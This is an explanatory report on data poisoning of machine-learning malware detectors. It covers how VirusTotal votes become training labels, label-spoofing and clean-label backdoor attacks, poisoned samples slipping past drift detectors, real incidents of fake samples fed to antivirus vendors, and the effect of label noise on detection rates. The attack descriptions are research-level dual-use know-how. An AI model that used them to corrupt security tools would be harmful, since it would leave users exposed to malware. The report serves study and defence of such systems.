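# Poisoning of Malware Classifiers and the Unequal Costs of Missed Malware and False Alarms

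## How does a learned malware detector work, and who labels its training data?

Malware is software designed to do harm, such as ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, or a remote access tool, which lets someone else control a victim's machine. A malware detector, or malware classifier, is a program that scores how likely a file is to be malicious and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Antivirus products long relied mainly on signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts extract from known malware, but a signature detects little beyond the malware it came from. A learned detector learns its scoring rule from a training set, a large collection of files labeled malicious or benign, so it can score files that no analyst has seen. But anyone who can corrupt the training files or their labels can change the rule, and researchers call this poisoning. A poisoned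 detector may miss malware (a false negative) or flag harmless software (a false positive, or false alarm), and the two errors do different harm.

In commercial products, the learned model is usually one of several layers. Vendors keep their designs secret, but Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, infer a typical order from what companies have disclosed. Signature matching comes first and takes hundredths of a second. Then a static model, which examines the file without running it, takes a fraction of a second, and a dynamic model, which watches the file run in an isolated environment, often takes several seconds. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, targeted the static model because so many products use it to stop a file before it runs.

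### From a file to a score

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), which introduced a large public benchmark for Windows malware, includes a sample record of one program that shows how little information a static detector has. The file is 33,334 bytes long, and its header describes a 32-bit program for Intel processors and gives a build date in April 2013. The program has no digital signature and imports 41 functions from system libraries, including one that returns how long the machine has been running. Its main code section has an entropy of about 6.4 bits per byte, where 8 would mean bytes that look random, as they do in compressed or encrypted code. It contains 170 readable strings, none of them a web address. The record also counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. These features don't establish whether the program is malicious, and the file is one of 300,000 in the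 collection that have no label.

A model needs a fixed-length list of numbers, but the names of libraries and functions vary without limit. Feature hashing therefore assigns each name to one of a fixed number of slots. EMBER uses 1,024 slots for imported functions, and the whole record becomes 2,351 numbers.

Android detectors draw on different material, chiefly the permissions that an app requests and the system functions that it calls. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, collected about 545,000 such features and recorded each one as present or absent. Their detector is a linear model, the simplest kind to follow. Every feature s has a weight w, and the score of an app x is the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

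f(x) = Σ w(s), over all features s in x

The detector flags the app if its score, f(x), exceeds a threshold t. For example, FakeInstaller is a malware family that hides in copies of popular apps and sends text messages to expensive numbers. On average across the family, a function that sends text messages adds 1.12 to the score, the permission to send them 0.84, the use of telephone hardware 0.57, a second messaging function 0.52 and the permission to read the phone's state 0.50. Together, these five features add 3.55. Features with negative weights lower the score.

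Training sets the weights. Drebin uses a support vector machine, which chooses the weights that separate the two labelled groups by the widest margin. Poisoning works by changing these weights. If enough apps that send premium messages entered the training set with the label "benign", the weights on those messaging features would shrink, and real FakeInstaller samples would score lower.

Most of the Windows benchmarks use gradient-boosted decision trees instead. Each tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the file's features, leading to an end point that holds a number, and the score combines the numbers from all the trees. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the earlier trees' remaining errors. Unlike in a linear model, a feature can count as suspicious only when another feature is also present. Anderson and Roth's baseline has 100 trees with 31 end points each.

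Neural networks pass their inputs through successive layers of weighted sums, and some read a file's raw bytes instead of a list of features. Anderson and Roth took ten days to train one of these, MalConv, and three hours to train the boosted trees. With false alarms held below 0.1% of benign files, MalConv caught 92.2% of the malware and the trees caught 92.99%. But on *SOREL-20M*, a much larger Windows benchmark, Harang and Rudd (2020) got better results from a neural network that used EMBER's features than from boosted trees, possibly because the network also learned to predict what each piece of malware does.

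General-purpose language models can also detect malware, but their accuracy is uneven. In *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026), a study of language models that sort files by static analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified at least 95% of benign files in every size group when verdicts were counted strictly. The share of malware it detected fell from 78% among the smallest files to 33% among the largest.

### From a score to a verdict

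The threshold turns the score into a decision. Anderson and Roth's trees, for example, give the result just quoted when they flag every file that scores above 0.871. Ponte and colleagues describe how a layered product may use two thresholds, clearing files below the lower one, blocking files above the upper one and sending the rest to dynamic analysis.

Every verdict has one of four outcomes. In its original evaluation, Drebin caught 94% of malware and wrongly flagged 1% of benign files. At those rates, a detector scanning 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious, would catch 94 malicious files, miss 6, wrongly flag 99 benign files and correctly clear the other 9,801.

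| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 94 (true positives) | 6 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
| Benign files | 99 (false positives, or false alarms) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,900 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of malware that the detector flags, here 94 of 100 files, or 94%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, here 94 of 193, or about 49%. Precision depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is the share of scanned files that are malicious. With 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files, the same detector would have a precision of about 99%.

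Lowering the threshold catches more malware but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Anderson and Roth's trees detect about 93% of malware at a 0.1% false positive rate and just over 98% at a 1% rate. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the whole curve as the chance that a randomly drawn piece of malware scores higher than a randomly drawn benign file. For these trees, it exceeds 0.999.

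### Labels by vote

All of these figures depend on someone knowing which files are malicious. An expert often needs around ten hours to characterise one malicious program, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020). At that pace, one analyst would need about 4,000 working years to label the 800,000 labelled files in EMBER, and Harang and Rudd put the training sets of commercial detectors at tens to hundreds of millions of files. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) also note in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* that skilled analysts may disagree about the same file.

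Researchers therefore take their labels from existing antivirus software. Anderson and Roth trace learned detection of Windows malware back to at least 2001, and the study from that year already used a McAfee scanner to label its files. Today the usual source is VirusTotal, a website that scans each submitted file with more than 70 antivirus products. Anyone may submit a file, and according to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service shares the results with the participating security companies, which use them to improve their products.

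VirusTotal reports each engine's result but does not decide whether a file is malicious. Dataset builders must choose how many engines have to flag a file before they label it malicious, and there is no standard number. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 papers that relied on the service. Fifty labeled a file malicious if a single engine flagged it, nine required between two and four engines, and fifteen required five or more. Others used a percentage or trusted a hand-picked group of engines.

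A low threshold for how many antivirus engines must flag a file lets in false alarms from individual engines, while a high one misses malware that few engines recognise. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, reports that requiring more engines made labels more reliable but substantially reduced recall. In *LAMDA* (2025), another Android benchmark, a threshold of four to six engines produced a "malware" group whose features overlapped heavily with those of benign apps.

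The engines' votes also change over time. Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 Windows files every day for more than a year. From day 50 to the end of the study, only 9.37% of the files kept the same verdict from every engine, and more than half of all changes were reversed almost at once. The verdicts of some groups of engines are also strongly correlated, so five matching votes can be weaker evidence than five independent ones. Shared mistakes can also affect the names of malware families. *AndroTruth* (2025), a benchmark that takes its family names from expert reports, warns that tools which merge the engines' answers can pass on such mistakes instead of correcting them.

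Four public datasets supply much of the evidence on learned detectors, and each has its own labelling rule. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents the newest, the successor to EMBER.

| Dataset | Contents | Rule for "malicious" | Rule for "benign" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign Android apps | At least 2 of 10 chosen engines flag the app | Fewer than 2 flag it | Arp and colleagues |
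| EMBER | 1.1 million Windows files, 300,000 of them unlabelled | More than 40 engines flag the file | No engine flags it | Anderson and Roth |
| SOREL-20M | Nearly 20 million Windows files | In-house label based on several sources | In-house label based on several sources | Harang and Rudd |
| EMBER2024 | 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows, Android and PDF | At least 5 engines without known ties flag the file | No engine flags it in a rescan at least 30 days after submission | Joyce and colleagues |

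The voting rule affects how accurate a detector appears. EMBER leaves out every file on which the engines were divided, and Anderson and Roth call it a relatively "easy" dataset. Raff and Nicholas object to such filtering because the contested files are likely to be the most important, and discarding them inflates the measured accuracy. At a false positive rate of 1%, boosted trees detect just over 98% of the malware in EMBER and 94.48% in EMBER2024. EMBER2024's looser voting rule may explain part of that gap, but the dataset also covers more file types and later malware, so the two figures do not isolate the rule's effect.

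Joyce and colleagues also set aside 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first but that qualified as malicious on a rescan at least 30 days later. A dataset built from first-day scans under the same rule would have labeled all of them benign. This is a realistic concern because 104 of the 115 papers in Zhu and colleagues' survey used a single snapshot of scan results. Training sets therefore contain wrong labels even before any attack. Test labels usually come from the same vote, so a published detection rate partly measures how well a model predicts what antivirus engines will agree on.

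Despite its age and easy labels, EMBER is still a common benchmark. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), for example, uses a classifier trained on its 2018 edition.

### Poisoning and its varieties

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts training samples or their labels, which changes the weights or trees of the resulting detector. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has corrupted or added. In evasion, the more familiar attack on detectors, the attacker leaves the trained detector unchanged and alters a piece of malware until it scores below the threshold.

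Availability poisoning makes the detector less accurate on files in general. In the example of 10,000 files, it might raise the misses from 6 to 20, or the false alarms from 99 to several hundred. Targeted poisoning changes the verdicts on chosen files or families and leaves other results mostly unchanged.

A backdoor is a rule, planted during training, that makes the detector classify a file as benign whenever it contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Severi and colleagues describe the attacker's ideal as a model that classifies ordinary files exactly as a clean model would, but classifies any malware containing the trigger as benign. The four counts in the table would then stay the same in a routine test, so researchers also report an attack success rate, the share of targeted or trigger-carrying files that get the verdict the attacker wanted. Terminology varies. The 2025 survey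 *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* separates all three kinds, whereas *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) contrasts availability attacks with "integrity" attacks, which leave overall accuracy intact but cause wrong verdicts on specific samples.

Attacks also differ in whether the labels are correct. In a clean-label attack, the added samples are labeled correctly; for example, a harmless program that contains the trigger enters the training set as benign. In a wrong-label attack, the labels are false because the attacker either changes them directly (label flipping) or manipulates both the files and their labels. Severi and colleagues consider clean-label attacks the natural choice against malware detectors, since the attacker does not control the antivirus engines that assign the labels. Lan and colleagues found a way around this with an attack they call label spoofing,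 in which the attacker alters a harmless app so that the engines label it malicious, and the false label then enters training sets.

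## How can corrupted samples reach the training set?

Malware authors want detectors to fail, and they supply much of the training data because they write the malicious files. They can also supply harmless files, because VirusTotal accepts uploads from anyone. According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), the service keeps antivirus engines' verdicts in a database that others can query, so a single upload can end up in many collections.

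Malware and harmless software both change, so old examples become a poor guide to new files. Researchers call this problem concept drift, and it means vendors can't protect themselves by freezing a good training set. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on one year of apps and tested it on later ones. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Retraining on new files counters the decline, but each round gives an attacker another chance to get corrupted samples into the training set.

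### Public submissions and antivirus votes

In a clean-label attack, the attacker can upload harmless programs that carry the trigger. An analyst who checks only the labels will find nothing wrong, because the labels are correct. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) assumes that detector builders take recent files from shared platforms, in volumes too large for anyone to notice subtle changes.

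To get a wrong label into the data, an attacker has to influence the antivirus vote. The label spoofing attack of Lan and colleagues works if anyone downstream treats the engines' votes as the truth, even if vendors don't retrain their main engines on uploaded files. Their altered but harmless apps drew flags from 20 engines on average, while many datasets require only four or five to label an app as malware. Training on such files pushes a detector towards false alarms.

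Antivirus verdicts also shift when nobody is attacking, as Zhu and colleagues found in their daily rescans. More recent data suggest that an old file's combined label is much steadier than the individual verdicts. Of 44,383 malicious apps from 2013 in *LAMDA*, only 24 (0.05%) now count as benign. This is possible because a file that 30 engines flag can lose several votes and still count as malicious. Labels are less settled for new files with few votes, and retraining depends on new files. Ordinary labeling errors also make an attack somewhat harder to notice, since a deliberately induced wrong label looks much like a mistake.

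### The analysts' labelling budget

Some detector builders pay experts to label a small number of new files, then add them to the training set. In active learning, the model's output helps determine which files are labeled, often those with the least certain verdicts. Expert labels should be more reliable than antivirus votes, but an attacker may be able to exploit the selection rule. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) presents an attack that uses this rule to get poisoned samples into the training set. The paper assumes that the attacker can read the model's parameters, and it covers active learning in general, not malware detection.

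McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning for Android Malware*, tested whether expert labelling repairs a detector that is already poisoned. They used about 259,000 apps, a tenth of them malicious. They flipped some of the labels on the apps from 2014, trained three kinds of model on them and then tested each model month by month on apps from 2015 to 2018. Every month, each model selected the apps it was least certain about for labelling and retraining. The researchers tried poisoning rates and labelling budgets from 2% to 16%.

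The poisoned detectors recovered slowly, taking nine months on average to come within 0.05 of the F1 score of a model that had never received the false labels. The recovery rate, which measures how stable the recovery is, averaged 70% at that tolerance and 42% when the scores had to match exactly. Higher poisoning rates delayed recovery even when the labelling budget was large.

These results probably make active learning look better than it is, because the experiment poisoned only the original training data. It did not include attempts to influence which new files the model selected or how the experts labelled them.

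### Tools that detect drift

A drift detector is a second model that flags new files that differ from the training data. Analysts inspect the files it ranks highest, which may then enter the next training set. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues warn in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024) that such a tool can misclassify poisoned files as ordinary change and pass them on for retraining. A few poisoned files can also go unnoticed among many genuinely new ones.

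Yang and colleagues at the University of Toronto attacked a neural-network malware classifier together with one of two drift detectors. One of these detectors, CADE, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the features from it. Training also pulls files of the same class together and pushes the two classes apart. CADE then compares a new file's distance from the centre of each class with the distances of that class's training files. A file that is an outlier for both classes counts as drifting.

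Transcendent, the other tool, multiplies two quantities:

score = credibility × confidence

Credibility is the share of training files in the predicted class that are at least as atypical of it as the new file. Confidence is 1 minus the same share for the other class. If the classifier calls a file benign, and the shares are 0.60 for the benign class and 0.02 for the malicious class, the score is credibility times confidence, 0.60 × 0.98, or about 0.59. If the file also fitted the benign class badly, with a share of 0.03, the score would be about 0.03, and analysts would see the file much sooner.

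Yang and colleagues simulated analysts who inspected the 500 most drifted files in a month's intake, which was 8% of the 6,212 Windows files and 12% of the 4,103 Android apps. An attack succeeded only if the classifier called a piece of malware benign and the drift detector left it out of those 500. The attacker knew 10% of the original training data, used it to build stand-in models, and used those models to design one change meant to work for any malware. The attacker then made the poison by adding the same change to harmless files. All labels stayed correct. The results were averaged over 30 runs.

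The attack success rate against the classifier alone was often close to 100%. But the same change to malware often worked almost as well on an unpoisoned detector, as these results for one type of stand-in model show.

| Files and size of the change | Success without poisoning | Success with poisoning | Poisoned files added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, smallest change tested | 77.7% | 85.5% | 1,000 |
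| Windows, largest change tested | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Android, up to 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% | 4,000 |
| Android, up to 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% | 4,000 |

Poisoning therefore helped most when the attacker could make only a small change, but even then it did not always help. With another stand-in model, the smallest change to Windows malware succeeded 78.5% of the time without poisoning and 73.7% with it.

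Once the drift detector was added, more poison could make the combined attack less successful. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the autoencoder has to rebuild every file. To tell many similar poisoned files apart, it has to spread them out, and there is little room near the benign centre, so files with the trigger end up further away and look more like drift. In one Windows test, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 increased the average distance of trigger-carrying files from that centre from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger autoencoder, which had room to spare on the same data, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. On the Android data, however, even the larger autoencoder pushed these files outwards.

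The poisoned files must also look unusual enough for the drift detector to select them for retraining, but malware with the same trigger must later look ordinary enough to escape inspection. To isolate the effect of the poison, the researchers added only the attacker's files at retraining, which made selection easy. In practice, genuine new files would compete with them for selection.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

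MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had submitted many samples to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples all had the same build time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. An unknown person had run an original file through a program that rewrites code. Most of the variants would not start, but several vendors still classified them as the ransomware.

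According to MITRE, the variants poisoned the data that learned models use to identify this family. The entry doesn't name an affected model, give a detection rate, or cite a fuller report. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the account and credits the same McAfee team, so it adds no independent confirmation. The variants resembled real ransomware and were labeled malicious, so training on them would be unlikely to make a detector start missing that ransomware.

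The other well-known case concerns false alarms. *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, an August 2015 Reuters story republished by iTnews, reported that the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had spent more than ten years tricking rivals into flagging harmless files. Its sources, two anonymous former employees, alleged that staff had inserted malicious code into common, legitimate files and submitted them anonymously to VirusTotal. Rival products would flag the altered file and then the clean original, because the two looked so alike. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast.

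Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said it had been a victim of the same kind of attack in 2012. When Reuters later asked about emails obtained from anonymous sources, Kaspersky Lab replied that they might not be genuine and repeated its denial. But the chief executive of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors that blindly accepted others' verdicts.

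In March 2013, many Microsoft customers complained that the company's antivirus program had quarantined printer code. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's anti-malware research, traced the problem to a legitimate file into which someone had inserted malicious code. Over the next few months, his team found hundreds and eventually thousands of similarly altered files. AVG's former technology chief described similar waves of bad samples, about four a year for four years, which stopped after the company introduced special filters. iTnews notes that Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Kaspersky Lab says that antivirus vendors met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks, and that the culprit remained unknown.

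One episode is undisputed because Kaspersky publicised it. In 2010 the company sent harmless files to VirusTotal (ten according to Reuters, twenty according to Kaspersky), and its own engine reported some or all of them as malicious. Reuters reported that as many as 14 other companies had declared all ten files dangerous within a week and a half. Such copying may explain some of the correlation between engines' verdicts.

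The MITRE case and the Reuters report show that outsiders can feed misleading files into the industry's shared data and that vendors may act on them. Neither shows a deployed model's detection rate falling. The harm Microsoft's customers reported was a false alarm, and the accounts do not establish that a learned model caused it.

### What the attacker must know and control

Studies of poisoning differ greatly in the attacker they assume. Their results are comparable only if the reader keeps those assumptions in view.

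| Attacker's position | What the attacker knows | What the attacker controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to the model | The model's parameters | Samples that compete for labelling | *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* |
| Access to the training set | Some or all of its contents | Labels on existing files | McFadden and colleagues |
| Partial knowledge | The features and 10% of the training data | New files with correct labels | Yang and colleagues |
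| Participating antivirus vendor | Its own engine's verdicts | One vote, which others may copy | The 2010 experiment by Kaspersky Lab |
| Submission only | Public information about engines and detectors | New files and, indirectly, their labels | Lan and colleagues |

The most realistic attacker can only submit files, as in the MITRE case and the case of the altered printer file. Full access is much harder to get because vendors keep their models secret, but assuming it is useful for finding out how bad an attack could get. Flipping labels directly would require a breach or an insider, but it is more plausible as a model of accidental errors in the antivirus vote.

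An attacker may also have partial knowledge of a detector. Many detectors learn from public datasets, which an attacker can download. For a commercial detector, Yang and colleagues justify their 10% figure by noting that information about well-known malware and common harmless programs is semi-public. Attackers can also learn about the features. MITRE describes an exercise in which researchers studied the part of an antivirus product that runs on the user's machine and learned which features its cloud-based detector used. Earlier research that Yang and colleagues cite found such knowledge important to the success of both evasion and poisoning.

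The assumption that most needs checking is how much of the training set an attacker can supply. Suppose an attacker supplied all 500 files allowed by a monthly inspection limit, and all of them entered the training set. They would make up about 1.4% of the Toronto group's class-balanced Windows data, but 0.0025% of a commercial set of 20 million files, where reaching 1% would take about 200,000 files. An attacker who uploads in bulk and relies on antivirus votes for the labels faces no such limit, but a sudden flood of similar files can attract attention, as it did at McAfee.

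## How far do mislabelled samples lower the detection rate?

The damage depends more on which files are mislabelled than on how many. Random labelling errors mostly shift a detector's scores, and a vendor with enough data can correct for this by moving the threshold. But when the errors are all in one kind of file, the detector learns a false rule about that kind. In one recent experiment, mislabelling half a percent of the training set was enough to cause this.

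### Random errors

Suppose that a share a of malware enters the training set labelled benign, a share b of benign files enters it labelled malicious, and chance alone picks the files. Among files with the same features, let p be the probability that a file is malicious. Such a file can carry the label "malicious" in two ways. It may be malware with the right label, which has probability (1 − a)p, or a benign file with the wrong one, which has probability b(1 − p). A model that learns from these labels estimates the sum of the two:

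q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + b

If a fifth of malware has the wrong label and every benign file has the right one, then a = 0.2 and b = 0, and a file with probability p of being malware gets a score of q = 0.8p. A detector that flags files when q exceeds 0.5 now flags them only when p exceeds 0.625. A file with a 60% chance of being malware scores 0.48 and is missed. The extra misses are all borderline files, with p between 0.5 and 0.625, because obvious malware, with p close to 1, still scores about 0.8.

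However, as long as a + b is less than 1, a file with a higher p also has a higher q, so the order of the files does not change. The ROC curve depends only on that order, so it stays the same, and the vendor can detect the missed malware by lowering the threshold. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gives the threshold that minimises total errors as (1 − a + b)/2, which is 0.4 in this example. A vendor that sets its threshold by counting false alarms on a trusted set of benign files does not need to know a or b.

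This repair takes plenty of data because random errors shrink the difference between any two files' probabilities by the factor 1 − a − b, so chance variation in a limited training set more easily puts files in the wrong order. The model must also be flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) cites a 2008 result by Long and Servedio showing that linear models trained with a broad class of standard methods can end up close to random guessing, even when the errors are random and equally common in both classes.

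Wrong labels in the test set also make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose the test set has equal numbers of malicious and benign files and the same labelling errors as above. A detector with a true AUC of 0.99 would then appear to have an AUC of about 0.91, according to a formula in the 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues. Most of the experiments below avoid this by corrupting only the training labels.

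### Benign files labelled malicious

Label spoofing produces the opposite error, with the immediate result being more false alarms rather than more misses. With a = 0 and b = 0.2, the formula becomes q = 0.8p + 0.2. A certainly harmless file now scores 0.2 instead of 0, and a cut-off of 0.5 on q is equivalent to a cut-off of 0.375 on p.

The classifier misses more malware when the vendor raises the detection threshold in response to higher scores for benign files. Antivirus companies have to do this because they tolerate very few false alarms. If every score moved exactly as the formula predicts, the higher threshold would restore the old detection rate. But with limited data, the scores of benign files rise unevenly, and those that resemble several mislabelled apps rise most. Under a strict limit on false alarms, the threshold depends on just these files.

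Suppose a vendor allows 10 false alarms among 1,000 benign files, and a threshold of 0.80 achieves this. After poisoning, 40 of the files score above 0.80, so the vendor has to raise the threshold to 0.92 to get back to 10. Malware that scores between 0.80 and 0.92 now gets through, even though nobody labelled any malware as benign.

### The AndroVenom experiments

Lan and colleagues measured this effect with AndroVenom, their implementation of label spoofing for Android. They first checked whether real antivirus engines would produce the false labels. They uploaded 160 altered but harmless apps to VirusTotal, which labelled all of them malicious. On average, 13 ± 2 of 62 engines flagged each app, though the paper's introduction gives an average of 20. As a control, the team rebuilt 20,284 harmless apps in the same way but left out the content meant to trigger the engines. No engine flagged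 any of them, so the rebuilding did not cause the flags. Thirteen votes are enough to label an app malicious in many datasets, but EMBER's stricter rule requires more than 40.

The alteration does not affect any feature that the tested detectors use, so a spoofed app differs to the model from the original only in its label. The researchers could therefore simulate the rest of the attack by changing labels in their own data, without adding more false records to VirusTotal.

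Their main dataset contained 20,769 benign and 20,329 malicious apps from late 2022 and early 2023. They trained on 80% of it, tested on the rest and repeated this with ten random splits. In each training set they relabelled between 328 and 6,575 benign apps as malicious. They describe the poisoning rates as shares of the benign apps, but these counts are 1% to 20% of the whole training set. At a rate of 10%, about a fifth of the benign apps had the wrong label, so b was about 0.2.

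Three of the models used Drebin's features: a linear support vector machine, boosted trees and a neural network. The other two were random forests, which combine the votes of many separately trained decision trees. One used MaMaDroid features, which record how likely one kind of system call is to follow another. The other used MalScan features, which record how central certain functions are in an app's network of calls. The researchers reset each model's threshold to hold the false positive rate (FPR) at 0.1% or 1%. The table gives the detection rate in percent, with the standard deviation across the ten splits.

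| Model | FPR | No poisoning | 1% poisoned | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Drebin | 0.1% | 60.1 ± 5.4 | 56.9 ± 5.9 | 48.1 ± 8.4 | 39.7 ± 5.5 | 23.4 ± 5.0 |
| Linear, Drebin | 1% | 92.4 ± 1.1 | 91.4 ± 1.0 | 86.5 ± 3.3 | 74.6 ± 2.1 | 57.3 ± 1.6 |
| Boosted trees, Drebin | 0.1% | 85.2 ± 4.3 | 83.9 ± 6.8 | 78.1 ± 6.5 | 76.8 ± 6.4 | 71.8 ± 8.2 |
| Boosted trees, Drebin | 1% | 96.5 ± 0.3 | 96.0 ± 0.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 91.3 ± 0.7 |
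| Neural network, Drebin | 0.1% | 54.9 ± 13.5 | 43.3 ± 13.5 | 14.7 ± 6.4 | 6.2 ± 2.2 | 7.9 ± 8.8 |
| Neural network, Drebin | 1% | 90.3 ± 1.0 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | 77.7 ± 3.8 | 56.6 ± 14.8 | 46.7 ± 17.1 |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 0.1% | 60.0 ± 9.2 | 56.4 ± 8.5 | 53.0 ± 9.1 | 50.1 ± 9.9 | 40.8 ± 12.0 |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 1% | 85.8 ± 1.2 | 85.0 ± 1.2 | 84.7 ± 1.2 | 83.5 ± 1.3 | 80.5 ± 2.0 |
| Random forest, MalScan | 0.1% | 67.8 ± 3.4 | 66.0 ± 10.0 | 67.0 ± 5.6 | 62.8 ± 6.8 | 56.2 ± 8.4 |
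| Random forest, MalScan | 1% | 88.4 ± 1.7 | 88.5 ± 1.2 | 87.6 ± 1.5 | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 81.6 ± 2.2 |

At 10% poisoning and a 0.1% false positive rate, the detection rate fell from 60.1% to 39.7% for the linear model, from 85.2% to 76.8% for the boosted trees and from 54.9% to 6.2% for the neural network. The researchers reset the thresholds, so a shift in scores alone cannot explain these losses. The models' ranking of the apps got worse, which means that about 33,000 training apps were not "enough data" for these models. The boosted trees came closest to the ideal case at the looser false positive limit of 1%, where they lost only 2.4 points even though a fifth of the benign apps had false labels.

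The standard deviations are wide at the 0.1% false-alarm limit because each test set held only about 4,150 benign apps. The limit allows four false alarms, so a few high-scoring benign apps determine the threshold. The results for 1% poisoning are hard to interpret because the linear model's loss of 3.2 points and the neural network's loss of 11.6 points are both smaller than their standard deviations. The paper's introduction says that poisoning 1% of the training set can lower performance by 15%, but in this table the losses for 1% poisoning at the 0.1% limit range from 1.3 to 11.6 points. The linear model's result is clearer at 10% poisoning, where its loss of 20.4 points is nearly four times the standard deviation. The boosted trees' loss of 8.4 points is only slightly larger than their standard deviation.

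If the vendor insists on catching 95% of malware, poisoning causes more false alarms instead of more missed malware. At 10% poisoning, the false positive rate rises from 0.6% to 1.4% for the boosted trees, from 1.7% to 6.0% for the linear model and from 2.1% to 11.1% for the neural network. In a scan of 9,900 benign files, the network's false alarms would rise from about 208 to about 1,099.

### Why some models lose more than others

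Lan and colleagues suggest that boosted trees resist poisoning because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. That explanation is doubtful, because a correct verdict on a mislabelled app counts as an error in training, and later trees will try to change it to match the wrong label.

The length of training may be a better explanation. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024), which studied general tabular data rather than malware, found boosted trees naturally robust to wrong labels, especially when both classes had equal error rates. Stopping training early kept the trees from fitting the false labels. AndroVenom's neural network, by contrast, went through its training data 5,000 times, which is probably enough to memorise individual labels. If so, its collapse may reflect how the researchers trained it more than a weakness of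 neural networks in general. The experiment did not vary the length of training, so it cannot show whether this was the cause.

More training data reduced the effect of poisoning on only some models. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 800 training apps, 10% poisoning lowered the boosted trees' detection rate by 11.1 points at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.4 points on the large dataset. From the small dataset to the large one, the linear model's loss fell less sharply, from 24.1 to 17.8 points, while the neural network's rose from 23.7 to 33.7. The small-scale figures are rough because each test set held only 100 benign apps, so a 1% false positive rate meant a single false alarm.

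### False alarms against one chosen app

Label spoofing can also make a detector classify a single harmless app as malware. Lan and colleagues simulated this with TikTok by generating slightly altered versions of its features, labelling them malicious and adding them to the training data.

At a 1% false positive rate, five variants, or 0.015% of the training set, made the linear model, the boosted trees and both random forests flag the real TikTok every time, and the neural network flag it 80% of the time. Other verdicts hardly changed, and the boosted trees' overall detection rate fell from 96.6% to 96.5%. So few files can have this effect because they are all close to the target, where there are few correctly labelled apps to outweigh them.

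At a 0.1% false positive rate, the results varied much more. The linear model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 variants in its training data. The boosted trees flagged it 30% of the time with 10 variants and every time with 500. The random forests were much easier to mislead, and the attack succeeded 90% and 80% of the time after five variants. A strict threshold can therefore protect a chosen app, at least with some models, but it also made general poisoning cause more missed malware. A filter for suspicious labels did not reliably stop the attack. The evidence covers one very popular app, and the researchers altered lists of features instead of building and uploading real variants.

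### Errors concentrated on similar malware

The formula for random errors gives every file the same a and b. In their 2016 paper, Menon and colleagues let both rates depend on the file x:

q(x) = (1 − a(x) − b(x))p(x) + b(x)

Labelling errors can make malware score lower than a program that is probably harmless. If a kind of disguised malware has p = 0.9 but the labelling process calls it benign 80% of the time, its score will be 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. An unusual but probably harmless program with p = 0.3 and no labelling errors will still score 0.3. Any threshold low enough to catch the malware will also flag this program, so moving the threshold can't correct the problem.

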